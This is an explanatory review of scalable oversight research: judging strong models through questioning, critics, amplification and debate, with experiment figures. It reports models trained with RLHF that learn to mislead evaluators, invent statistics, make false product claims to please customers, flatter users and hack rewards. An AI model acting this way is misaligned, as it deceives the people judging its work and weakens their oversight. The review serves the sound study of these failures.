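# Getting reliable answers from capable AI models: questioning, criticism, amplification and debate

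## The problem of judging answers from a model that knows more than you do

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks where the systems know more or can do more than the people. Most of its founding proposals date from 2016 to 2018. In these proposals, a person questions a model, gets a second model to criticise the answer, splits a hard question into easier ones, or listens to two models argue. Each proposal has a protocol, a set of rules that determine who speaks and in what order, what each side sees, and how the judge decides.

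A programming contest problem shows the difficulty. People queue at a cinema, each with a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. A ticket costs 25 roubles, and the clerk starts with an empty till. A model writes a program that should print YES if the clerk can serve everyone in order with the right change, and NO otherwise. Someone who can't read code can't tell whether the program is correct, and even a programmer can test a few queues, see the right answers, and still miss a queue on which it fails.

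The judge is the person who has to decide whether an answer is correct, though in many experiments a weaker model stands in for that person. The capability gap is the difference in knowledge or skill between the judge and the model that answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) creates this gap in some tasks by showing the strong model an article that the judge never sees. In other tasks, both have the same facts, but the judge is worse at the mathematics. Ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenters know and the judge does not. For the cinema program, it is a set of hidden tests. These methods are meant for use outside experiments, where there may be nobody who knows the correct answer.

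### How approval becomes a training signal

Human judgement also shapes the models themselves through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and on example answers. People compare pairs of its outputs and pick the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It usually gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). A learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the assumption behind this method, which is that people can often recognise a good output even when nobody could write down a formula for one.

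Suppose a model is right half the time, and judges approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and judges approve 70% of them, overall approval rises to 75% with no gain in accuracy, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. To reach 75% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 87.5% of the time. If judges cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, they approve both at the same rate, and a reward based on their approval no longer depends on accuracy.

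### The experiment of Wen and colleagues, and what came after

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in people, using two tasks. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 evaluators who could see the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems that includes the cinema queue problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

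The experiments used small models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs. For the questions, the team tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' outputs. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

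Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. Approval did.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

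Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the result. In the cinema queue example, evaluators caught the earlier model's mistake from one line that could look up a position outside the list. The later model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five tests that the evaluators wrote.

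Part of this result has not held up well. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code cut each story to under 500 tokens. It estimates, using GPT-4o, that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the text that was left, so the model mostly could not learn to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the story at all, so they could not check whether its answers were correct. In a rerun of the general-reward setting with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training.

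In a response printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and his co-authors replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the passage imitates a person with no time to read it. The second point has some force, but the first has little, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. Chandna and colleagues, however, reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They looked for reward going up while accuracy went down, and did not test whether the new model's remaining errors convince more people. Because of the truncation, the question-answering rows of the table measure what happens when the reward carries almost no information about the truth, and they are poor evidence of how often that happens in ordinary training. The programming row is less affected, though the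 code also cut off about a third of the problem statements.

A simulated shop provides better evidence for the mechanism. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave a model data about products while the customer could see only their prices, and compared the model's claims before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. When the data did not show whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the data showed that the feature was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Probabilities taken from the model's multiple-choice answers suggest that it still had the facts after training, but that its claims depended on them less. An obvious remedy is to let raters see how the advice turns out, and *RLHS* (2025) reports that feedback given after a simulated outcome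 produces more useful models.

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), "aimed to please the user". OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. User clicks are a cruder signal than comparisons by paid annotators, so this case does not establish how badly a model would behave if its training process were careful.

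Models can also learn to please and mislead users before any training on human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs) at each training stage of three open model families. Most of it was present before preference training, which raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were small, and their preference training learned from ranked pairs without a separate reward model, so the result bears only indirectly on RLHF as described above.

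### When checking is easier than producing

Every method in this field relies on the claim that checking an answer takes less skill or effort than producing it. Sometimes this is plainly true. Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 can take 24 trial divisions by hand, one for each prime up to 89. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, and the judge need not trust the model at all. If a number has six hundred digits and is the product of two large primes, a computer can still multiply the factors in an instant, but no published method lets ordinary computers find them in any practical time.

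A judge might ask a model whether a rise in the minimum wage cost jobs in some region. The model answers no, in forty pages that cite thirty studies. To check this, the judge has to read the studies, find out which ones the model left out, and redo some of the statistics, which is most of the work of writing the forty pages. The judge could check only a sample of the steps, but if the argument has 100 steps and one is faulty, checking ten at random finds the fault only one time in ten. A model can also easily produce text that looks like such an argument. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic figures, and the evaluator agreed because of the statistics.

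A model can present an easy claim in a form that is hard to check. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) mentions a simple piece of arithmetic that a model splits into sub-claims (smaller claims on which the larger one rests), which take far more computation to check than the original sum. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends on how the model presents it as well as on the question, and much of the work on protocols tries to make models present answers in a form the judge can handle.

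### An answer now, or a reward for training

A protocol can be used to judge a model's answers or to train the model. When it is used to judge answers, the judge follows the exchange and reaches a verdict, and someone acts on it. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, with the aim of improving the answers the model gives when nobody runs the protocol. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use debate for training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model proposes a solution, another attacks it, and a judge model decides whether the solution was correct. After training, they keep only the first model's opening answer.

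A judge's mistakes do more harm during training than at answer time, when the model is no longer being trained. A judge who is wrong about one ordinary answer in twenty may be good enough at answer time. But training strengthens whatever earned reward, including the answers the judge wrongly approved, so the model drifts towards the kinds of mistakes the judge misses. This is called reward hacking, and researchers have measured it directly. Good results at answer time are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a training method. Kenton and colleagues make this point about their own tests, which cover only answer time.

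### Baselines and calibration

Experimenters test whether a protocol helps by comparing it with simpler baselines. In direct answering, the judge answers the question with no help from the stronger model. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters usually assign the answer so that the consultant defends the wrong one half the time, which means a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They also concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. A protocol that beats consultancy but not direct answering leaves the judge no more accurate than it would be without help.

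A judge should be calibrated as well as accurate. A judge is calibrated if the answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. Suppose two judges each decide 100 questions and get 80 right. The first says "80% sure" every time and is calibrated. The second says "95% sure" every time and is overconfident, so anyone relying on those verdicts expects 5 errors and gets 20. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The calibrated judge scores 0.16 and the overconfident one about 0.18.

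Stated confidence needs careful interpretation, though, because it can depend on how experimenters pay evaluators. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for "unsure". An evaluator who guessed and claimed full confidence would earn $5 on average. The team chose these payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and warns against reading the confidence figures as probabilities.

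As a control in the same experiment, the team trained models on true correctness instead of apparent correctness. Accuracy went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and on the reading questions the unconvincing explanations led evaluators to choose "unsure". A correct answer with an unconvincing explanation is of little use to a judge, who must either reject it or take it on trust and so also accept wrong answers that look just like it. Rejecting it is worse in training, since the model then gets no reward for being right.

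### What a method can ask a person to check

Protocols differ mainly in what they leave for the judge to do. In one protocol, the judge might check the whole answer with help. For the cinema program, this would mean asking the model why the program treats a 100-rouble note as it does, then ruling on the whole program.

The judge might instead check a criticism. A critic, meaning a model that looks for faults in another model's answer, claims that the program prints YES for the queue 25, 25, 50, 50, 100. The judge can run the program to see whether it does, and can work out the right answer by hand. After four customers the clerk holds two 50-rouble notes and cannot give 75 roubles in change, so the right answer is NO.

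In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of a model and combining the results. Only a small piece needs checking at any one time, such as the rule for handling 50-rouble notes.

In debate, two models argue against each other, each rewarded for winning, and narrow their dispute to a single point. The judge has to settle only that point, which might be whether the clerk still has a 25-rouble note when the fifth customer reaches the window.

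## One person questioning one model

In the simplest protocol, one person questions one model and then decides what to believe. This works only if a person who doesn't know the answer can still expose a wrong one by asking questions. For example, someone who asks twice how the cinema program handles a 100-rouble note might get two explanations that can't both be true, and would know something is wrong without reading the code.

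### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who works on risks from advanced AI, proposed testing this assumption with a design she called sandwiching. The model's knowledge of the task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method they like, but without any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result.

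*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) explains the design with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor, along with outdated studies and bad advice from social media. A group with no medical training tries to get only the good advice out of it, without consulting a doctor or a medical book. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay the same. Doctors then mark the answers the group kept. If the marks are poor, the researchers change the method and run the test again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt at a new task, with nobody to mark the result.

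### Ten people and an unreliable assistant

The 2022 experiment was a simplified version of this. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. This helped them learn which ways of questioning worked, but people who rely on a model that knows more than they do wouldn't get that feedback.

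The team used two sets of multiple-choice questions, with four possible answers per question. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and many of them need specialist knowledge. QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used later, tests reading comprehension with stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they could search the story and skim parts of it but not read it all.

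The model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was trained with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. It was far weaker than today's models and often wrong. Ten contract workers, five for each set, each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. They could ask the model anything and clear the conversation at any time, which was useful because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes.

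| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

These figures exclude two of the ten participants, one from each group of five. Without the model's help, each scored far higher than the rest of their group (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) and higher than the model. Excluding them is defensible because the design requires people who know less than the model, but they were also the people the model was least likely to help.

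On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They often asked it for definitions before showing it the question. One question concerned a deed that restricted land to single houses on plots of at least two acres. The participant had the model define three of the four legal terms offered as answers, asked which of them such a restriction would be, then had it define the fourth. After a reset, the participant asked it the whole question. Both times, the model correctly answered "negative covenant."

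On QuALITY, the most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer and then look for that quotation in the story. Some errors were obvious from the reply alone. When one participant asked whether a character called Dennis ever gets mugged, the model said yes, then described a space battle with no mugging in it.

The model's help also made people too confident on MMLU. On 84 of the 100 questions, the combined vote of the four participants reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims because they sounded plausible, and concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes decisions.

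### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person and a model together beat either one alone, but this does not show that the person's questions exposed the model's errors. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts of the Bowman experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY.

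The reanalysis suggests that participants may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. The message counts alone are weak evidence for this, because people send more messages about hard questions and would get more of those wrong even if every message helped.

But answering the questions you know and copying the model on the rest would produce a gain. Suppose a person has 100 four-option questions, knows the answer to 40 and has no idea about the other 60. Alone, they score about 55, from 40 known answers and about 15 lucky guesses. A model that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of question scores 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the 60, the score is 40 + 36 = 76. All of the 16-point gain over the model comes from questions the person could have answered without it. On the other 60, the model makes 24 mistakes and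 the person catches none of them.

| Model | Model alone | Person and model | Mistakes caught where the person didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 76 | 0 of 24 |
| Strong, mistakes spread evenly | 95 | 97 | 0 of 3 |
| Strong, knows everything the person knows | 95 | 95 | 0 of 5 |

As the model improves, the gain disappears and the person is left copying answers. The gain can even become a loss. If the person is wrong about 4 of the 40 answers they think they know, and a strong model's mistakes are spread evenly, they score 36 + 57 = 93, which is worse than if they had copied every answer.

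The same calculation comes close to the real MMLU result. People alone got 57.2% right, which is what they would score if they knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had copied the model on the questions they didn't know, and it had been right on 57.2% of those, they would have scored 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4% with the model's help. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people always know when they know an answer, and that the model does no worse on the questions people can't answer. Still, skill at questioning isn't needed to explain the MMLU result.

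QuALITY gives better evidence than MMLU that questioning helps. The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, and participants reached 77%. Recchia and colleagues think the strategy would have been no use there because nobody had time to read the story, but this is a slight overstatement, since people alone scored well above the 25% they would get by guessing. Participants also had the story in front of them, so a good question could lead them to a passage they could read and judge for themselves, whereas an MMLU participant who asked the model for a definition had nothing to compare it with.

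### Two experiments on questions people could not answer

Recchia and colleagues then tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. They wrote or adapted two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people speak.

In their chat experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and spent about seven minutes on each question. The experimenters chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. They gave participants the questioning methods that had seemed to work in 2022. Half the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation began.

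Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model. Afterwards, those who hadn't seen the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who had seen the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Overall, the arguments did not significantly change accuracy, though they seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong. The experimenters had not planned that last comparison, so it needs replicating.

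An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives a nearly direct count of how often questioning exposed an error. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. They got 72 of these questions right, fewer than the 96 or so expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 were successes for unrelated reasons. For instance, four participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six had learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40 conversations, about a fifth of the 192, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both.

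Even those 40 may not carry over to better models. Catching contradictions doesn't work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently. The most successful questioner in the study held long conversations with the model. When the experimenters had GPT-3.5 imitate this person's questioning on 72 new questions, its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra reasoning a long conversation makes the model do. If so, the gain came from better answers, and the person was no better at telling when an answer was wrong.

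For the main experiment, the team hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. This time, participants read a written answer from GPT-4 instead of questioning the model. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes on online research without AI tools. They stated a probability for each answer at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer, and again after the research. Half of them also received six research questions written by GPT-4 to help check its answer. For a Lojban translation, one of these was to look up the exact meaning of "klaku".

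The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and participants who didn't were right 74% of the time. The team had planned for enough people to detect a gain of about 8 percentage points, but scores varied so little between participants that a real gain of more than about two points is unlikely. In the first of two waves, which had 67 people, those with research questions did slightly worse than those without. In the second wave, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, the two groups did about equally well. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its research questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

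More worryingly, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. One misled participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Researching a wrong answer should, on average, lower the confidence of someone who weighs evidence correctly. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction half the time when the answer is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Finding a contradiction should divide the odds that the answer is right by ten (0.05 / 0.5), while finding none should multiply them by only 1.9 (0.95 / 0.5). But these participants' confidence in wrong answers did not fall on average.

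The paper attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. That's plausible, but people may also have misunderstood what they found, since the questions were specialist and only twelve had wrong answers. Their judgement still had some value, because they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two of them scored higher than any of those participants. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that GPT-4's answer improved on what people could find in 20 minutes with a search engine.

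Recchia and colleagues write that their null results apply only to the simple protocols and settings they tested, and are little evidence about "the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They used two-option questions and non-expert judges, and did not test debates of several turns. They argue for using open consultancy as a baseline, where the model defends the answer it favours instead of an assigned one. This baseline is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy because trusting the model works well until it makes a mistake. They know of no published test in which a protocol with human judges beat it when the consultant was a frontier model (one of the most capable available).

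### Questioning as an interactive proof

These experiments let people question or research as they saw fit and then counted the errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead ask when a person would be justified in accepting the model's claim. They borrow the interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, and the rules must make it unlikely that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover answers. In their version, the model is the prover and the person is the verifier, who may make mistakes while checking.

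The main example is a conference schedule. A model has written it and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, and draws one at random. If the requirement is about a speaker called Lee, the model has to point to Lee's entries, and the organiser compares them with the records. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel starting at 10:15, the check fails and the organiser rejects the claim. If the check passes, the organiser draws again.

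The number of passes needed depends on two figures. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. With 20 requirements, at least one of which fails, q is 19/20, or 0.95. Let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A botched check might always pass, so the chance that a false claim passes a check is at most

Q = 1 − c(1 − q).

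The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/Q after each passed check. They reject the claim if a check fails or time runs out. They accept it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the score has to reach 20.

The rule works because the score of a false claim can't rise on average. It grows by a factor of 1/Q with a probability of at most Q, and otherwise falls to zero. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked. A true claim gets a weaker guarantee, because each extra check gives it another chance to fail. Its chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the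 chance that the person checks correctly.

Random checks work poorly for the schedule. With 20 requirements and a person who never errs, the score reaches 20 only after 59 passed checks, whereas checking every requirement once would take 20 checks and give a definite answer. If the person does 98% of checks correctly, the review needs 60 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule drops to about 30%, even if the model always answers adequately. Random checks are worthwhile only when a false claim is likely to fail each one.

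Some mathematical claims can be checked with far less work than redoing the calculation. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large grids of numbers (matrices). A person can multiply both the claimed result and the original matrices by a random list of zeros and ones, then compare the two outcomes. Each check catches a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication, given the same total effort. Under their assumptions, the five checks accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and the full multiplication at most 6.2%, so only the five checks meet a 5% limit. The comparison depends on a guess about how mentally taxing the full multiplication is. If that figure is halved, the full multiplication meets the limit too.

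To use the method, a person needs a claim that is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout the review, defensible values for q and c, and enough time for the checks. People can often keep a claim fixed, and comparing two times in a schedule is easy. The value of q is much harder to establish. The MMLU participants asked for definitions and compared the model's answers before and after a reset. Nobody can say how often a false answer survives this comparison, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Searching a story for a quotation is easy to do correctly, but a genuine quotation can be taken out of context, and there is no figure for how often this happens. For the forty-page argument about the minimum wage, a person couldn't even write the list of requirements to draw from.

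The protocol treats questions like these as clarification. They can guide the person towards suspicious points but add nothing to the score. The person may use these suspicions to choose some of the checks, as long as every check has a fixed chance of being a random draw from the full list. If that chance is one half, the person needs roughly twice as many passes.

The paper has no data on people. In its simulations, one model questioned another about graduate-level science and about *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The answers that the questioner accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest with some pairs of models, but not with others. When the experimenters told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its defences. The simulations give no value of c for a human judge, and the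 guarantees can't be applied to one without it.

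## Critics and checkable solutions

A person who questions a model has to guess where its mistake might be. A critic searches for mistakes instead. It quotes the part of the answer it objects to and explains why, so the person only has to decide whether the objection is right. Developers can also train the model to write solutions in which mistakes are easy to see.

### Critics that imitate people

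In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained critics on a summarising task, which was to describe one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. One story was about a king called Steve, and the summary placed him in a medieval kingdom. A useful criticism was that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

Annotators first wrote summaries, and the team trained a model to imitate them. Annotators then criticised that model's summaries, and the team trained a new model on both the summaries and the criticisms. In a third round, annotators marked which of the model's own criticisms were valid and useful, and the model learned to predict those marks too. Because the same model wrote the summaries and criticised them, the critic was never less capable than the writer.

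In the main experiment, annotators listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the criticisms listed about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra faults were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

A longer list could mean that people accepted whatever the model offered. To test this, the team asked annotators to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and to record the flaw. Other annotators found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged every criticism, and considered 73% valid when the annotator had worked alone and 71% when the model had helped. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with the model's help, which implies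 that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

The criticisms also changed people's ratings, which matters because RLHF trains models on such human judgements. Annotators working alone found a fault in 54% of the model's own summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With the criticisms, they found a fault in 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9.

Saunders's team compared five models to see whether critics keep up as authors improve. Annotators found fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries free of faults, but more than 30% of the strongest model's. Even among summaries with a known fault, any given critic found those by stronger models harder to criticise. But the models improved faster as critics than as authors, so a stronger model was more likely to write a useful criticism of its own faulty summary. The method depends on this trend, which was less consistent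 on four artificial tasks, including adding numbers and sorting words. Saunders's team also did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which could reward an author for faults that nobody notices.

They also looked for flaws that a model can detect but does not put into words. The model wrote two summaries, and the team chose between them in two ways. The first was to take the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The second was to have the model criticise both, ask people how serious each criticism was, and take the summary with the less serious criticisms. The first method picked better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in stronger models. This suggests that the model's criticisms leave out some of the flaws it detects. However, the model might instead have recognised the writing style of annotators whose summaries tend to be poor,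 in which case it had no specific flaw to report.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise computer code rather than summaries. They used RLHF instead of imitation. RLHF requires people to say which of several criticisms is best, which is difficult when they do not know whether the program has errors or what they are.

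The team's solution was to have contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written programs. Each contractor described the bug as a reviewer would, and ran an existing critic on the program three times to confirm that it missed the bug at least once, though the team did not strictly enforce this requirement. The same contractor, knowing exactly where the bug was, then rated several criticisms of the program. The team trained the critic on these ratings with RLHF. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

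The team also added a search, in which the critic wrote 28 candidate criticisms of each program. Each candidate's score was the reward model's score plus a bonus for every passage it objected to, and the search kept the candidate with the highest score. A larger bonus produces longer criticisms, which catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same programs, typically spending about fifty minutes on each. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each review, preferred CriticGPT's to the human one more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers. McAleese's team thinks people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they did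 not know some of the code libraries.

The comparison on planted bugs favours CriticGPT because it had trained mostly on bugs of that kind. The natural bugs are a fairer test, but a human rater had already caught each one, so the set left out the bugs that people overlook, which are the ones a critic is most needed for.

A good criticism can reduce the judge's work. For example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir, and it checked whether the file's full path began with that text. CriticGPT objected that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. Someone who has never written Python can confirm this, because /safedir-old/notes.txt also begins with /safedir. CriticGPT also exaggerated two lesser complaints in the same review.

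### Faults that do not exist

Critics also invent faults. Contractors found both invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often in the models' reviews than in people's. CriticGPT's reviews had fewer of both than ordinary ChatGPT's, but McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, mostly by keeping or deleting comments, the edited versions were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs.

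The harm done by an invented fault depends on whether the judge can check it. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs are faulty, and that the judge would otherwise accept them all. A critic finds the bug in 8 of the faulty programs and invents bugs in 27 of the 90 sound ones. A judge who can test every objection rejects the 8 faulty programs and accepts the 27 sound ones, making 2 errors instead of 10. A judge who cannot test the objections and believes them all also rejects the 27 sound programs, making 29 errors instead of 10.

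The team also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had rated flawless. When it raised a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. Without criticisms, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Most of these answers were not code, so the critic's skill seems to carry over to other tasks. But nobody had ground truth for these answers, and the criticisms may have led some reviewers to see faults that weren't there.

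When the team did compare verdicts with ground truth, the critic gave no significant help. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem, one that passed the hidden tests and one that failed, along with a criticism of each. They had twenty minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. McAleese's team suspects that the problems were too hard for the critic. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them even once, while the critic had a single attempt to find the fault. The critic was also an early version without the search. Still, this experiment was the closest to the situation critics are meant for, where a person cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one unaided.

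### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge may reject a faulty program because of a bug that doesn't exist. Most experiments would count this as a success because the verdict is right, but the judge may accept the next faulty program if nobody invents a bug in it. To detect such cases, experimenters need to know what the actual error is, as well as whether the program is correct.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of this kind in *FindTheFlaws*. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and one contains sentence-by-sentence notes on answers about law, surgery and Lojban. Experts marked which solutions are flawed and, for most of the material, where or why they go wrong. The team then scored models from 2024 and 2025 on telling sound solutions from flawed ones and on naming the error.

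On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions, but worse at identifying what was wrong with them. On medical questions chosen to be hard for models, the best model identified the recorded error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician did so in 34%. These figures need some caution, because another model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and someone who noticed a different real error could be marked wrong. Even so, a clinician who misses most of the recorded errors is in a poor position to judge which of a critic's objections are sound.

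If a judge cannot check a criticism, a second critic could criticise it, and so on. Each criticism is meant to be narrower and easier to check than the text before it. This is sometimes called recursive self-critiquing. For example, one critic might claim that the cinema program fails on a certain queue, and a second might reply that the clerk does have the change for that queue, so the judge only has to count notes. Saunders and colleagues proposed critics of critics as a next step, as part of recursive reward modelling, a wider plan in which people use trained assistants to help train further assistants.

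In one of the programming datasets, each item consists of a program and an argument that the program is right or wrong, and the reader has to judge the argument. On a scale where 1 is perfect, expert programmers scored 0.98 when they judged programs directly and 0.89 when they judged arguments about programs. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different proportions of good and bad items, but it gives no sign that judging the arguments was easier.

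The experts also identified the recorded problem in only 60% of the bad arguments. Among arguments that reached the right verdict about the program for the wrong reasons, the experts identified the problem in 26% and the best model in 40%. Experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the misses may be different descriptions of the same fault. Even so, a second critic seems likely to struggle when the first correctly calls a program faulty but gives a false reason.

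### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

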